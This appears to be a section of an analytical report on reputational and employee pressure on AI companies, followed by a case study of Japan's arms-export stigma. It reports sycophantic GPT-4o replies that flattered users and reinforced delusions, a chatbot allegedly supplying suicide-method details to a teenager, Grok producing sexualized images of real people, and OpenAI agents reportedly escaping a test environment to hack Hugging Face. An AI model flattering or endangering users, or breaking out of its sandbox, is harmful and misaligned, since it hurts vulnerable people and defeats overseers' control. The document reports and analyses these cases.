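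Gemini's predecessor, Bard, made a more trivial mistake that cost Alphabet far more. In a promotional video, it credited the wrong telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Popchanovska and colleagues report that Alphabet's shares fell by up to 9% in a day, cutting its market value by about $100 billion. The mistake was harmless, so investors were presumably worried about whether Google could compete with OpenAI.

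Private conversations can do much more damage before anyone notices. Popchanovska and colleagues describe the death of a 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI. ChatGPT had allegedly given him details of suicide methods and at times discouraged him from telling his family. Nobody outside the conversation could have protested while it was going on.

After a lawsuit over another teenager's suicide, Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, said it had hired a head of trust and safety and more safety engineers. In 2025 it barred under-18s from open-ended chat. This was a larger sacrifice than most in the table because it turned away a whole group of users. But the company was also defending itself in court, so bad publicity was only part of the reason.

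Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta removed those passages in August 2025, after reporters obtained a copy of the rules. The rules had been just as dangerous before the leak, when critics had no text to cite.

Even obvious harm does not always bring a quick response. In August 2025, Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* mentioned that xAI, Musk's AI company, had made it trivial to create fake nudes of celebrities. In January 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok was still producing sexualized images of real people for its users, and many of the people depicted were not users themselves. xAI restricted the tool that month, after regulators in several countries had intervened.

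### When users demanded the riskier model

Public pressure can also push a company towards a more dangerous product, as it did when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o. After the embarrassment in April, OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to flatter people less. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores for replies to a fixed set of realistic messages, with 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model. Lower scores mean less sycophancy. In early tests on real conversations, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less among paying users.

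According to the same document, GPT-5's standard model did significantly worse than GPT-4o at avoiding threatening hate speech and one kind of sexual content, although OpenAI judged the sexual lapses to be minor. OpenAI probably also had reasons other than safety for the switch, since a single default model is simpler to offer and may be cheaper to run. Still, OpenAI's own measurements showed that GPT-4o was worse on flattery.

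Users began complaining almost as soon as OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7. The Hans India's *OpenAI Revives GPT-4o After GPT-5 Backlash, Restores Choice for Plus Users* dated the decision to restore GPT-4o to the next day, while Platformer dated Altman's announcement to Sunday, August 10. Ticong (2025) reported in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* that some customers had cancelled. Within days GPT-4o was again a standard option for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again, according to VentureBeat.

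*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts that used the hashtag #keep4o on X over nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Many people also resented having no choice of model. The posts came from only 381 accounts, at a time when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. The sample covers one hashtag in English, and many people also complained on Reddit, so the protest was certainly larger. The protesters were still a small share of ChatGPT's users, but they included subscribers who could stop paying.

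The people a flattering chatbot harms most may be the least likely to object to it. On the weekend of the protest, Platformer noted, *The New York Times* published an analysis of 300 hours of conversation between ChatGPT and a man who briefly believed he had discovered a formula that could take down the internet. He had no reason to complain while he believed it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make their attachment itself a safety problem.

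Altman wrote in an August 10 post, quoted in Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone*, that a small percentage of users could not clearly tell reality from fiction, and that OpenAI did not want its AI to reinforce a fragile person's delusions. OpenAI restored GPT-4o anyway. It also made GPT-5 warmer, adding phrases such as "Good question", and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Futurism observed that OpenAI had not explained how praising people's questions differed from flattering them.

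The protesters also had a reasonable case, because they had built GPT-4o into their work or private lives and OpenAI took it away without warning. Lai describes a similar episode in 2023, when the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play and some users grieved as if their companion had died. Abrupt changes can therefore hurt people even when they are made for safety. Platformer argued that companies should give several months' notice before retiring a model, unless it poses a risk of catastrophic harm.

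Users' approval had also helped cause the problem. OpenAI had trained the April update to GPT-4o partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people gave ChatGPT's answers, which can favour agreeable replies. A public outcry made OpenAI withdraw the update. Less than four months later, another outcry made it bring back a version of GPT-4o that, although not the April one, flattered people more than the model that had replaced it.

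### Anger that OpenAI outlasted

OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, 15 days after announcing the decision on January 29 (OpenAI, 2026). It said that newer models now had the warmth and help with creative work that people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates demand, because OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying users. ChatGPT also had hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% was still hundreds of thousands of people.

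Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, described desperate users trying to recreate GPT-4o themselves. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) later sorted about 57,000 posts from the movement by subject. The largest group, 30%, covered people's experiences with GPT-4o and their trust in OpenAI. About 10% raised broader questions, such as whether a company should have the power to remove a model that people depend on.

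OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the company went ahead with removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, although outside developers could still use the model. By then most customers had accepted an alternative, so OpenAI had less to lose than in August. Given the evidence about flattery, ignoring the protest was probably the safer decision. Whether a company gives way to public pressure is therefore not a reliable sign of how responsible it is.

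### What famous cases leave out

The table includes only episodes in which a company changed course, so it cannot show how often an outcry succeeds. It also over-represents well-known consumer products, whose users can post the evidence online. When a bank's software wrongly rejects a loan application, the applicant may never learn that an AI was involved.

Restrictions were far less common in the incident records that Popchanovska and colleagues collected than in the table, so the table is not typical of those incidents. The researchers found no reported response in 2,803 of the records (29%). Of the rest, between 19.5% and 25.2%, depending on the database, included a report that someone had restricted, suspended or withdrawn a system or its use, and between 33.5% and 44.6% included a report of action by courts, police or regulators.

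These percentages have their own biases. Journalists are more likely to report a lawsuit than a quiet repair, so the share for legal action may be too high. Because the researchers often relied on the first article about an incident, they would also have missed a withdrawal that came a week later. Some of the 2,803 records without a response did not describe an AI incident. The researchers also did not record which incidents had caused an outcry, so the figures do not show how often an outcry led to a response.

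Much of the evidence about why companies change or withdraw products comes from the companies themselves, which would usually rather credit user feedback than admit that they feared a regulator or had released unfinished software. In its account of the April rollback, OpenAI mentions both user feedback and its own internal monitoring but does not say which persuaded it to act.

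## What employees have been able to stop

Employees can object to an AI product before the public knows it exists. Since 2018, their protests have helped persuade Google to give up a military contract and Meta to stop recording its staff's keystrokes. Other protests of similar size have achieved nothing.

### Where their bargaining power comes from

Few people know how to build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that competition for these researchers drove the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. A company that pays so much to hire someone will tolerate a lot to keep them. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives have to prioritize safety and embrace regulation to retain top researchers.

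Those researchers also have an audience on X. Their employers mostly let them post what they like there, and some researchers use it to criticize company policy.

Owning shares can strengthen or weaken employees' position. Employees usually earn their shares over several years. Curi lists favorable vesting schedules among the perks of elite researchers, who can then resign without giving up as much. But employees who own shares also gain when the company grows. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman was back within five days. This was probably the most effective staff revolt at an AI company so far, but it was not about making a product safer. Many of those employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that the dismissal put at risk.

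Contracts can also keep employees quiet. Until OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms in 2024, departing employees who refused them risked losing shares they had already earned.

### Project Maven

In September 2017 Google won a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to pick out vehicles and other objects in drone footage. According to The Intercept (2018), Google tried to conceal its role by working through another contractor. Reporters revealed Google's involvement in March 2018.

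Google said the work was for "non-offensive uses only". Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, assured employees that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. In an open letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, employees replied that the military could easily use it for those tasks once Google had delivered it. They wanted Google to cancel the project immediately and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology".

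Much of the Google employees' argument was about reputation. In their letter, reprinted in Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*, they predicted that Maven would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent". They rejected the excuse that Microsoft and Amazon were also taking part, arguing that Google had more to lose because its motto was "don't be evil" and billions of people used its products.

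About 3,000 employees had signed the letter by early April and more than 4,000 by June, or almost 5% of the roughly 85,000 people then working for Google's parent, Alphabet. About a dozen resigned. Gizmodo (2018) called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision, and one of those who resigned complained about how managers had treated employees' concerns. More than 700 academics signed a separate letter against the contract.

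On June 1 Greene told her staff there would be "no follow-on to Maven" when the contract ended (Fortune, *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests*, 2018). She reportedly said the backlash had been bad for the company (Android Authority, 2018). Wakabayashi and Shane wrote in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (2018) that Google hoped to head off a rebellion. No law prevented Google from renewing, so this is one of the clearest cases of reputational pressure changing what an AI company did.

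The change was limited. Google kept working on Maven until the contract expired in March 2019, and it did not promise to refuse other military AI work. Greene's division was still pursuing a Pentagon cloud contract worth billions. Maven was worth only $9 million at first, though The Intercept found that Google expected it to grow to $250 million a year. Even that would have been about 0.2% of Alphabet's 2017 revenue. *S* in the deterrence condition was therefore small, so a modest threat to recruitment could outweigh it.

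### What Google promised afterwards

On June 7, 2018, Pichai published a set of AI principles. City A.M.'s *Google chief executive Sundar Pichai sets out AI principles* lists four kinds of technology that Google pledged not to pursue:

- those that do more harm than good, or probably would;
- weapons, and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help others to do so;
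- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- those whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

This was less than the employees had asked for. Google could have argued that even Maven satisfied the rule on weapons, because the software's principal purpose was to label objects in video. Pichai also said Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, according to *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons*.

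The protest may not have been the only reason for the principles. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* reported that Google had been working on such policies for years. But Pichai published the principles within a week of the Maven decision, during the uproar, so the protest at least seems to have affected the timing. The principles were voluntary, and Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025.

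### Later protests over military work

In April 2024, Google employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and California over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli government. Google kept the contract and dismissed 28 people within days, and about 50 in all by the organizers' count.

Microsoft partly met its employees' demands in 2025, but only after a newspaper investigation. Employees had been protesting over its Israeli contracts for more than a year, and the company had dismissed several of them, some after a sit-in at the office of its president, Brad Smith. In August the Guardian and its partners reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. In September Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and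 AI services. Microsoft already had a rule against using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, so Smith could present the decision as enforcing that rule, without conceding that protesters were setting policy. The company continued its other work for Israel.

Google's staff tried again in 2026, when the company negotiated a deal to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that nearly 600 employees, later around 1,000, signed a letter opposing the deal after news of it leaked. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said he had spent two months trying to prevent it. Google went ahead with the deal and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

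A thousand people was about 0.5% of Alphabet's workforce, a tenth of the share that had signed the Maven letter. One reason for the smaller share is that many employees did not know about the deal. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google afterwards shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organize. She also blamed layoffs across the industry and employers' belief that AI may replace engineers. If she is right, the technology AI companies are developing reduces their own employees' influence, although the researchers who are hardest to replace will presumably lose theirs last.

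Refusing had also become riskier for Google. In 2018 it could drop Maven and lose little more than the contract. By the time Google signed the Gemini deal, the Pentagon had ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products because Anthropic had refused similar terms. OpenAI, xAI and others had accepted such terms, which gave Google's managers a precedent to cite and left employees who wanted to quit in protest with fewer places to go.

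### OpenAI's president and his political donations

In 2025 Greg Brockman and his wife promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). It campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter AI regulation.

In May 2026 OpenAI employees pressed its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, about the company's links to the fund. An employee described the meeting as tense, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On June 1 the company stated in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that no outside political group spoke for OpenAI and that Brockman had donated in a personal capacity. Some employees were pleased. Transformer pointed out that the statement did not mention that Lehane had advised on the fund's creation, and that the head of an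 affiliated group had described OpenAI as one of his funders. OpenAI and the fund denied that the company had given any money.

Some employees funded the other side. Fearn (2026) reported in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that by July seven of them had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports candidates who favor tighter safety rules. One research engineer gave $200,000 of that. Guardrails Alliance had raised about $742,000 by the end of June, compared with $75.8 million for Leading the Future. The donations could not match Brockman's money, but they showed reporters and politicians that people who study AI's risks at OpenAI disagreed with its president.

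At the end of September, *The New York Times* reported that Brockman would not pay the remaining $25 million to the fund, which had already received the first $25 million. Lovely (2026), drawing on internal messages, credited staff in the title *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*. Brockman had told them in June that he felt terrible about the distraction and had "no plans to donate more at this time". But Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, also describes a wider backlash, in which voters had turned against AI and about 100 Democratic campaign workers had urged their party to refuse the fund's money. Staff pressure probably mattered, since Brockman addressed his message to them, but it was not the only pressure on him.

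OpenAI also changed its own lobbying. Employees had objected to its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, and within weeks the company stopped supporting the bill and endorsed a much stronger one. Researchers told Curi that they had helped bring about such shifts. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the pace of its technological progress ultimately drives its policy.

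### When staff are protecting themselves

Meta announced in April 2026 that it would log employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train AI models to use computers. More than 1,500 workers signed a petition against the plan. By June 3 Meta was letting staff pause the logging for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, according to Toohey (2026) in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*. Three weeks later Meta paused the whole program, after what IBTimes UK's *'Watching Really Smart People'* (2026) called a privacy scare over the data it had collected.

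The Meta petition had only about 50% more signatures than the Google employees' letter on the Gemini deal, yet Meta gave way and Google did not. Employees may have more influence over matters that directly affect them, because each has a personal reason to object and the company needs their cooperation. When the likely victims are strangers abroad, an employee who protests risks a job for someone else's benefit. Two cases are too few to establish this, though, and the privacy scare may have worried Meta's lawyers more than the petition did.

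Staff sometimes appeal to the company's interests when they object to its plans. In November 2026 more than 540 Google employees and contractors signed a union petition opposing a change to Google's services for schools. Google planned to turn off AI for pupils by default, but any school that wanted Google Search would have to accept its AI features too. The petitioners warned that schools might respond by "shutting out Google products altogether", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Google staff push back on cutting off Search for schools*. Google did not immediately comment.

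The table sorts these disputes by outcome. "Public" means that staff were mainly worried about people outside the company.

| Dispute | Staff action | Whose interests? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, Google, 2018 | Over 4,000 signatures, about 12 resignations | Public | Conduct changed: Google did not renew |
| Israeli military unit, Microsoft, 2025 | Protests and sit-ins | Public | Conduct changed: Microsoft disabled some services |
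| Illinois liability bill, OpenAI, 2026 | Internal objections | Public | Conduct changed: OpenAI backed a stronger bill |
| Brockman's donations, 2026 | Internal pressure, rival donations | Public | Conduct changed: he withheld $25 million |
| Keystroke logging, Meta, 2026 | Over 1,500 signatures | Staff | Conduct changed: Meta paused the program |
| OpenAI's links to the fund, 2026 | Tense meeting with Lehane | Public | Wording changed |
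| Project Nimbus, Google, 2024 | Sit-ins, about 50 dismissals | Public | No change |
| Pentagon's use of Gemini, Google, 2026 | About 1,000 signatures | Public | No change |
| AI in school search, Google, 2026 | Over 540 signatures | Public | No change reported at the time of the petition |

Only the Maven and Microsoft disputes ended with a company restricting who could use its AI or what it could be used for. As with withdrawn products, successes are easier to find than failures.

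### Whether staff have stopped a frontier model

None of these disputes was about whether to release a frontier model, but by late 2026 employees were openly arguing about that. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates and reported that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several feared executives would choose profits over safety.

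OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even to its own detriment, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. The delay was real restraint, but neither company attributed its decision to staff pressure. OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update even though some of its testers had doubts, which is a discouraging precedent. Still, staff may well have stopped a frontier release without anyone outside hearing of it.

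Stopping a release would not remove every danger. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." In July 2026 OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mills, the models responsible had not been released.

That month employees also asked for a way to slow the whole industry. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the number of signatures on the day their letter appeared, and *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) now lists 1,171. The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research, which is a narrower request than the call for a slowdown that some headlines described. They explained that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone,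 the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues described in 2019.

This letter is hard to describe as pressure on management, because its signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It contained no request for any company to withhold a model.

### Resigning, and getting fired

Other employees have given up on changing their companies from inside. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within days of each other in February 2026. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and attacked its safety practices, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns. A resignation can inform the public, but it also removes someone who might have objected to later decisions.

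On October 1 news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face hack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside research firm auditing the incident. Forlini (2026) set out the competing accounts in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. OpenAI said all three had mishandled sensitive information, but it did not disclose specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the hack. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it fired him over how he communicated with METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email, using access she had asked it to remove.

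Outsiders cannot tell who is right. In a joint letter, the three argued that the abrupt dismissals were making their former colleagues "afraid to speak". That could be true even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because employees who do not know exactly what their colleagues did wrong may avoid anything that might resemble it, including frank conversations with an outside auditor.

### Who should decide

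Managers respond that employees do not set company policy. After the 2024 sit-ins, Pichai told staff that Google was a business and not a place to "debate politics". OpenAI's spokesperson was gentler in 2026, welcoming internal debate but saying that it does not determine the company's positions.

This objection has some merit, since AI researchers are unelected and the public may not share their views on war or regulation. Their influence can also make a company hard to deal with. Officials in Washington complained to Curi that AI companies opposed rules at some points and supported them at others, and one source close to the administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. But executives such as Pichai and Altman are unelected too, and an employee who refuses to build something decides only how to use their own labor. The company can still try to hire someone else.

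Some employees now ask for much less than a veto. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff should use what little leverage they had left to get more transparency, because Google had never clearly told them it was negotiating with the Pentagon.

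## Japan's arms makers: a stigma backed by export rules

Google's employees objected to particular contracts, but in Japan, as in Germany, people disapproved of the whole arms industry for decades. Japan's case therefore shows the effects of a bad reputation over a longer period. But the Japanese government also banned almost all arms exports from 1976 to 2014, so separating the effect of the stigma from that of the ban takes some care.

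### How selling arms became shameful

Japan surrendered in 1945 with many of its cities burned. The ANU Japan Institute's *Defining a ‘normal’ country* traces the country's postwar pacifism partly to a sense of victimhood, because many Japanese had lost relatives on distant battlefields and felt their leaders had deceived them into an unwinnable war. The American-led occupation banned arms production and began to break up the conglomerates it blamed for militarism, including Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, according to Hughes in *Japan’s defence industry*. Article 9 of the new constitution renounced war. Conservative politicians read it as still allowing forces for self-defense, and Japan founded its Self-Defense Forces in 1954.

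Japanese companies were once willing to sell weapons abroad, and *Comparative Study of Defense Industries* (Oue, Ogi and Inoue, 2023) mentions postwar exports of guns and ammunition to Southeast Asia. In 1967 Prime Minister Eisaku Satō ruled out arms sales to communist states, countries under a United Nations embargo, and countries in or near a conflict. Manufacturers that hoped to sell military aircraft pressed for looser rules, but their lobbying led opposition parties to demand stricter ones. In 1976 Takeo Miki's government extended the policy of restraint to every country, citing the spirit of the constitution. After that, even companies that had wanted to export stopped asking, to avoid the political risk.

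The ban therefore arose partly from hostility to the arms trade, and it then gave that hostility official backing. Leading politicians were proud of the ban. The Japan Times (2024) quotes Kiichi Miyazawa, the foreign minister in 1976, as saying that Japan had not sunk so low that it needed to make money from weapons.

### Shells from an air-conditioning company

Japan kept making arms for itself. Domestic factories supplied about 90% of the Self-Defense Forces' equipment from the 1950s to the early 2010s (Pajon 2026, *Japan's Defense Industry Goes Global*). Most of the work went to large civilian companies. Hughes explains that officials and industrialists planned it that way because they wanted arms production to serve civilian industry rather than become a separate sector that depended on military orders. The small share of arms in these companies' sales therefore doesn't by itself show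 that they were ashamed of making them.

The companies' silence is better evidence. In early 2023 Reuters asked ten military suppliers for interviews with the managers of their defense units, and only Mitsubishi Electric, which also makes fridges and vacuum cleaners, agreed. Its defense unit makes radars and missiles and brought in about 4% of the company's $34 billion in sales, Kelly and Kaneko reported in *Japan battles to persuade its big brands to join military buildout*. The head of the unit, Masahiko Arai, said other companies were "troubled by reputation risk". An official at another big supplier said that Chinese customers had expressed discomfort when defense came up. China is Japan's largest trading partner, and companies feared they could lose business there because of resentment over the war.

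Companies often called their weapons "special equipment". Daikin, which earns 90% of its revenue from air conditioning, made artillery and mortar shells at a plant in Osaka but did not list them on its website. A woman who had lived near the plant for more than 40 years told Kelly and Kaneko that she had never known it made shells. Daikin denied keeping the business secret or worrying about its reputation.

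A stigma gives a company a reason to limit the work it is ashamed of, but also a reason to hide it. Daikin's silence about its shells lowered the chance of a scandal, because neighbors could not object to shells they had never heard of, but it did not reduce the number of shells the company made.

### Why companies left

More than 100 companies gave up defense work in the two decades before 2023, according to The Diplomat's *Japan’s Defense Industry Is Hindered by Self-Imposed Constraints*. The stigma may not be the only reason, because defense was also a poor business. Companies had a single customer, and because they could not export, they made expensive equipment in small batches. Pajon cites an estimate that Japan's F-2 fighter cost nearly three times as much as a comparable American F-16. Japanese companies' operating margins on defense were mostly below 5%, compared with 10% or more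 for big American contractors.

Under the defense ministry's pricing formula, they should have earned more. Oue and colleagues explain that the ministry usually set a price by adding a standard profit of about 7.2% to a company's estimated costs. If costs rose after the company had signed, the company paid the difference. If a company agreed a price of ¥1,072 million based on expected costs of ¥1,000 million, a 5% rise in costs would cut its profit from ¥72 million to ¥22 million, or about 2% of the price. Contracts often ran for several years, while the yen was weakening and imported parts were getting more expensive. The price of certain imported parts for one transport plane and one patrol plane rose by 300% after production began.

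The best-known departures fit this explanation. Daicel and Sumitomo Heavy gave Reuters the reasons listed for them in the table, and the other reasons come from Oue and colleagues' analysis.

| Company | What it stopped making | Likely or stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Komatsu | Light armored vehicles | Weak demand for army vehicles and thin margins |
| Daicel, 2020 | Ejection systems for pilots | Low profitability |
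| Sumitomo Heavy Industries, 2021 | Machine guns | Difficulty in maintaining production and training engineers |
| Yokogawa Electric, 2021 | Aircraft displays | More imported aircraft, and a slump in civil aviation during the pandemic |
| KYB, 2022 | Aircraft hydraulics | The same |

Japan's defense planners had shifted from preparing to repel an invasion on land to stopping an enemy farther away. They bought more missiles and aircraft, many of them American, while spending on major land equipment stayed at roughly ¥20–30 billion a year for 15 years. The government also canceled a new armored personnel carrier project that Komatsu had taken part in, and later chose a Finnish vehicle.

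Companies might not admit to leaving out of embarrassment, so their stated reasons are not conclusive. But the timing also suggests a financial motive. The Japan Times dates the peak of postwar pacifism to 1976, and the departures came decades later, after the defense budget had begun ten straight years of decline in 2002. Equipment's share of that budget fell from about 28% in 1988 to 17% in 2018, according to Hughes. If shame had been the main cause, the household names would probably have left first. But Daikin and Mitsubishi Electric stayed, and most of the companies in the table sell mainly to other businesses.

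Pajon thinks the fear of being seen as "merchants of death" reinforced companies' decisions to leave. That is plausible, because a company earning 2% on a product has little reason to tolerate embarrassment over it. But reputation was probably a minor cause of the departures.

### Where reputation mattered more

Reputation had more influence over whether companies would expand their arms business. Mitsubishi Electric's arms sales came to about $1.4 billion and its other sales to about $32.6 billion. If it earned 5% on both, increasing its arms sales by 10% would add about $7 million in profit. The company would lose all of that gain if the publicity drove away about 0.4% of its other sales. A manager who thought such a loss even slightly likely would keep the arms unit but leave it small. In the deterrence condition, *S* was tiny compared with the profit at risk.

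In 2014 Prime Minister Shinzo Abe replaced the export ban with rules that allowed sales of non-lethal equipment for rescue, transport, early warning, surveillance and minesweeping. The change was a partial test of whether the ban alone had been holding companies back. By September 2023 they had exported only one kind of finished product, an air surveillance radar that Mitsubishi Electric sold to the Philippines for about $100 million. The companies' own reluctance had become one of the main limits on the government's policy.

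Reputation was part of that reluctance. One executive told The Diplomat that expanding the defense business could damage the company's name. In 2023 a Toyota subsidiary refused to supply a Latvian company with engines for a military vehicle, citing its "business scope and policy" (Reuters, *Rattled by Trump, US allies eye Japan’s biggest arms opening since WW2*, 2026). The subsidiary did not say that it was protecting its reputation.

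But the companies had other reasons to hesitate. Their equipment was expensive and designed for Japan's own forces, and they had little experience of selling abroad. The government pushed some of them into bidding to build submarines for Australia, and in 2016 they lost to a French company. *Japan’s New Defense Export Policy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the "deep scars" this left. Kelly and Kaneko found that suppliers told the defense ministry in private talks that they worried about low profits, factories that might stand idle after the military buildup, and their public image. Arai's biggest concern was what would happen when the buildup ended. *Understanding the Relaxation of Japan’s Defence Export Rules*, from the British defense institute RUSI, likewise attributes the industry's slow response after 2022 to doubts about future spending.

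Not all companies were as reluctant as they looked. A company that dislikes publicity may still lobby for business it wants, and *Buying Policy* (2025), by the Japanese investigative newsroom Tansa, reports that military contractors worked to loosen the export rules.

### Bigger orders and looser rules

In December 2022, ten months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida's government adopted a new security strategy and a five-year military plan worth $315 billion. The strategy treated the arms industry as part of Japan's defenses, so the industry's poor profits became a national problem. The government prepared a law to raise margins on military equipment from a few percent to as much as 15% and to provide state-owned factories that companies could use without risking their own money. In 2023, parliament passed an act to support the industry.

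Higher margins on arms sales give a company more reason to put up with public disapproval, even if the public is just as hostile. If Mitsubishi Electric earned 15% on the extra arms sales in the earlier example, its added profit would be about $20 million. It could then lose 1.25% of its other sales before the expansion reduced its total profit, three times as much as in that example.

Japan loosened its export rules in two further steps. In 2023 Kishida's government let companies that made foreign weapons under license, including lethal ones, sell them to the country that had granted the license, which allowed Japan to send Patriot missiles to the United States. The second, larger step came after Komeito, a centrist party that had restrained the ruling Liberal Democrats on defense, left the governing coalition in October 2025 and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi won a landslide in February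 2026. On April 21 her government abolished the five non-lethal categories. Companies may now export fighter aircraft, missiles and warships, case by case, to countries that have signed a transfer agreement with Japan, of which there were 17 in April.

Kenji Kobayashi, a vice president in Toshiba's defense division, told Reuters in April 2026 that "reputational risk is not what it used to be." Toshiba planned to hire about 500 people over three years. Mitsubishi Electric was advertising for someone to sell fighter aircraft and other military equipment overseas, and Arai expected his unit's sales to grow by 50% by 2031. At Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, defense has grown from about a tenth of revenue to about a fifth, and the company is expanding its aerospace and defense workforce by nearly 30% between 2024 and 2027, according to CSIS.

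These hiring plans show that companies want more staff, but not whether the stigma still deters recruits. CSIS notes that defense units used to struggle to attract people because companies sent their best talent to more profitable divisions. It attributes today's shortages to Japan's shrinking population and to the need for specialized skills and security clearances.

The six Japanese companies among the world's 100 largest arms producers earned $17.7 billion from arms in 2025, 23% more than the year before, according to *Japanese Firms' Arms Revenues Grow 23 Pct in 2025* (2026). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which compiled the figures, attributes the growth to Japan's own military buildup. Takaichi's export rules cannot explain the growth because they came later.

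Newcomers are also entering the arms business for the money. Aster, which used to rely on sales of parts for Toyota vehicles, began supplying motors for military drones in 2025 and already gets a tenth of its revenue from defense. Its chief executive called drones "a much better business" in Japan Today's *From horsepower to firepower, Japan draws auto suppliers into major arms buildup*. A parts maker like Aster has little to fear from shoppers, who have probably never heard of it. But Reuters found that some companies that make both weapons and consumer goods still worry that arms sales will put customers off.

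### Threat first, companies last

Japan began making more substantial exceptions to its arms export ban in the early 2000s, which CSIS attributes to growing concern about China and North Korea. The defense ministry still gives the same explanation. *Japan's defence industry push* (Sim, 2026) reports that the ministry's August 2026 white paper called China the greatest strategic challenge Japan has faced and also cited lessons from Ukraine's defense against Russia.

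Abe then introduced new export rules, although only 17% of people supported them in 2014, according to Pajon. By the end of 2025, a government poll found more than 68% in favor of defense transfers. The two polls used different questions, so the real change may be smaller than 51 points.

Public opinion has shifted more on defending Japan than on arming other countries. In a government survey published in March 2023, 41.5% wanted larger Self-Defense Forces, up from 29.1% five years earlier. But in a poll taken in June and July 2026, after Takaichi's decision, 53% still wanted the government to keep the ban on lethal exports or reconsider its policy, according to Japan Today's *76% in Japan support upholding 3 nonnuclear principles*.

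Companies changed last, after defense spending rose. In March 2023, three months after the new strategy, nine of ten suppliers were still avoiding interviews. By April 2026, defense spending had grown by more than 60% in four years, and Toshiba was openly dismissing the reputational risk. The spending may not have changed executives' minds, because the threat from China could have influenced them directly. But they cannot simply have been following public opinion, since they were preparing to export weapons that most of the public did not want sold.

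They could do so partly because disapproval rarely became action. Pajon found no large public mobilization against Takaichi's decision. In May 2026 Japan saw its largest demonstration in support of the pacifist constitution, but Steptoe, a law firm that advises businesses on the region, saw few signs that such opposition would stop the defense reforms. Daikin's neighbor in Osaka said in 2023 that she wished the company would give up military work but knew that was unrealistic "given how the world is".

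The fear of losing business in China was better founded. In the first half of 2026, China put 40 Japanese companies on its export control list and another 40 on a watch list. Japanese companies had worried about uneasy customers, but the Chinese government imposed formal restrictions, which have not yet stopped Japan's rearmament.

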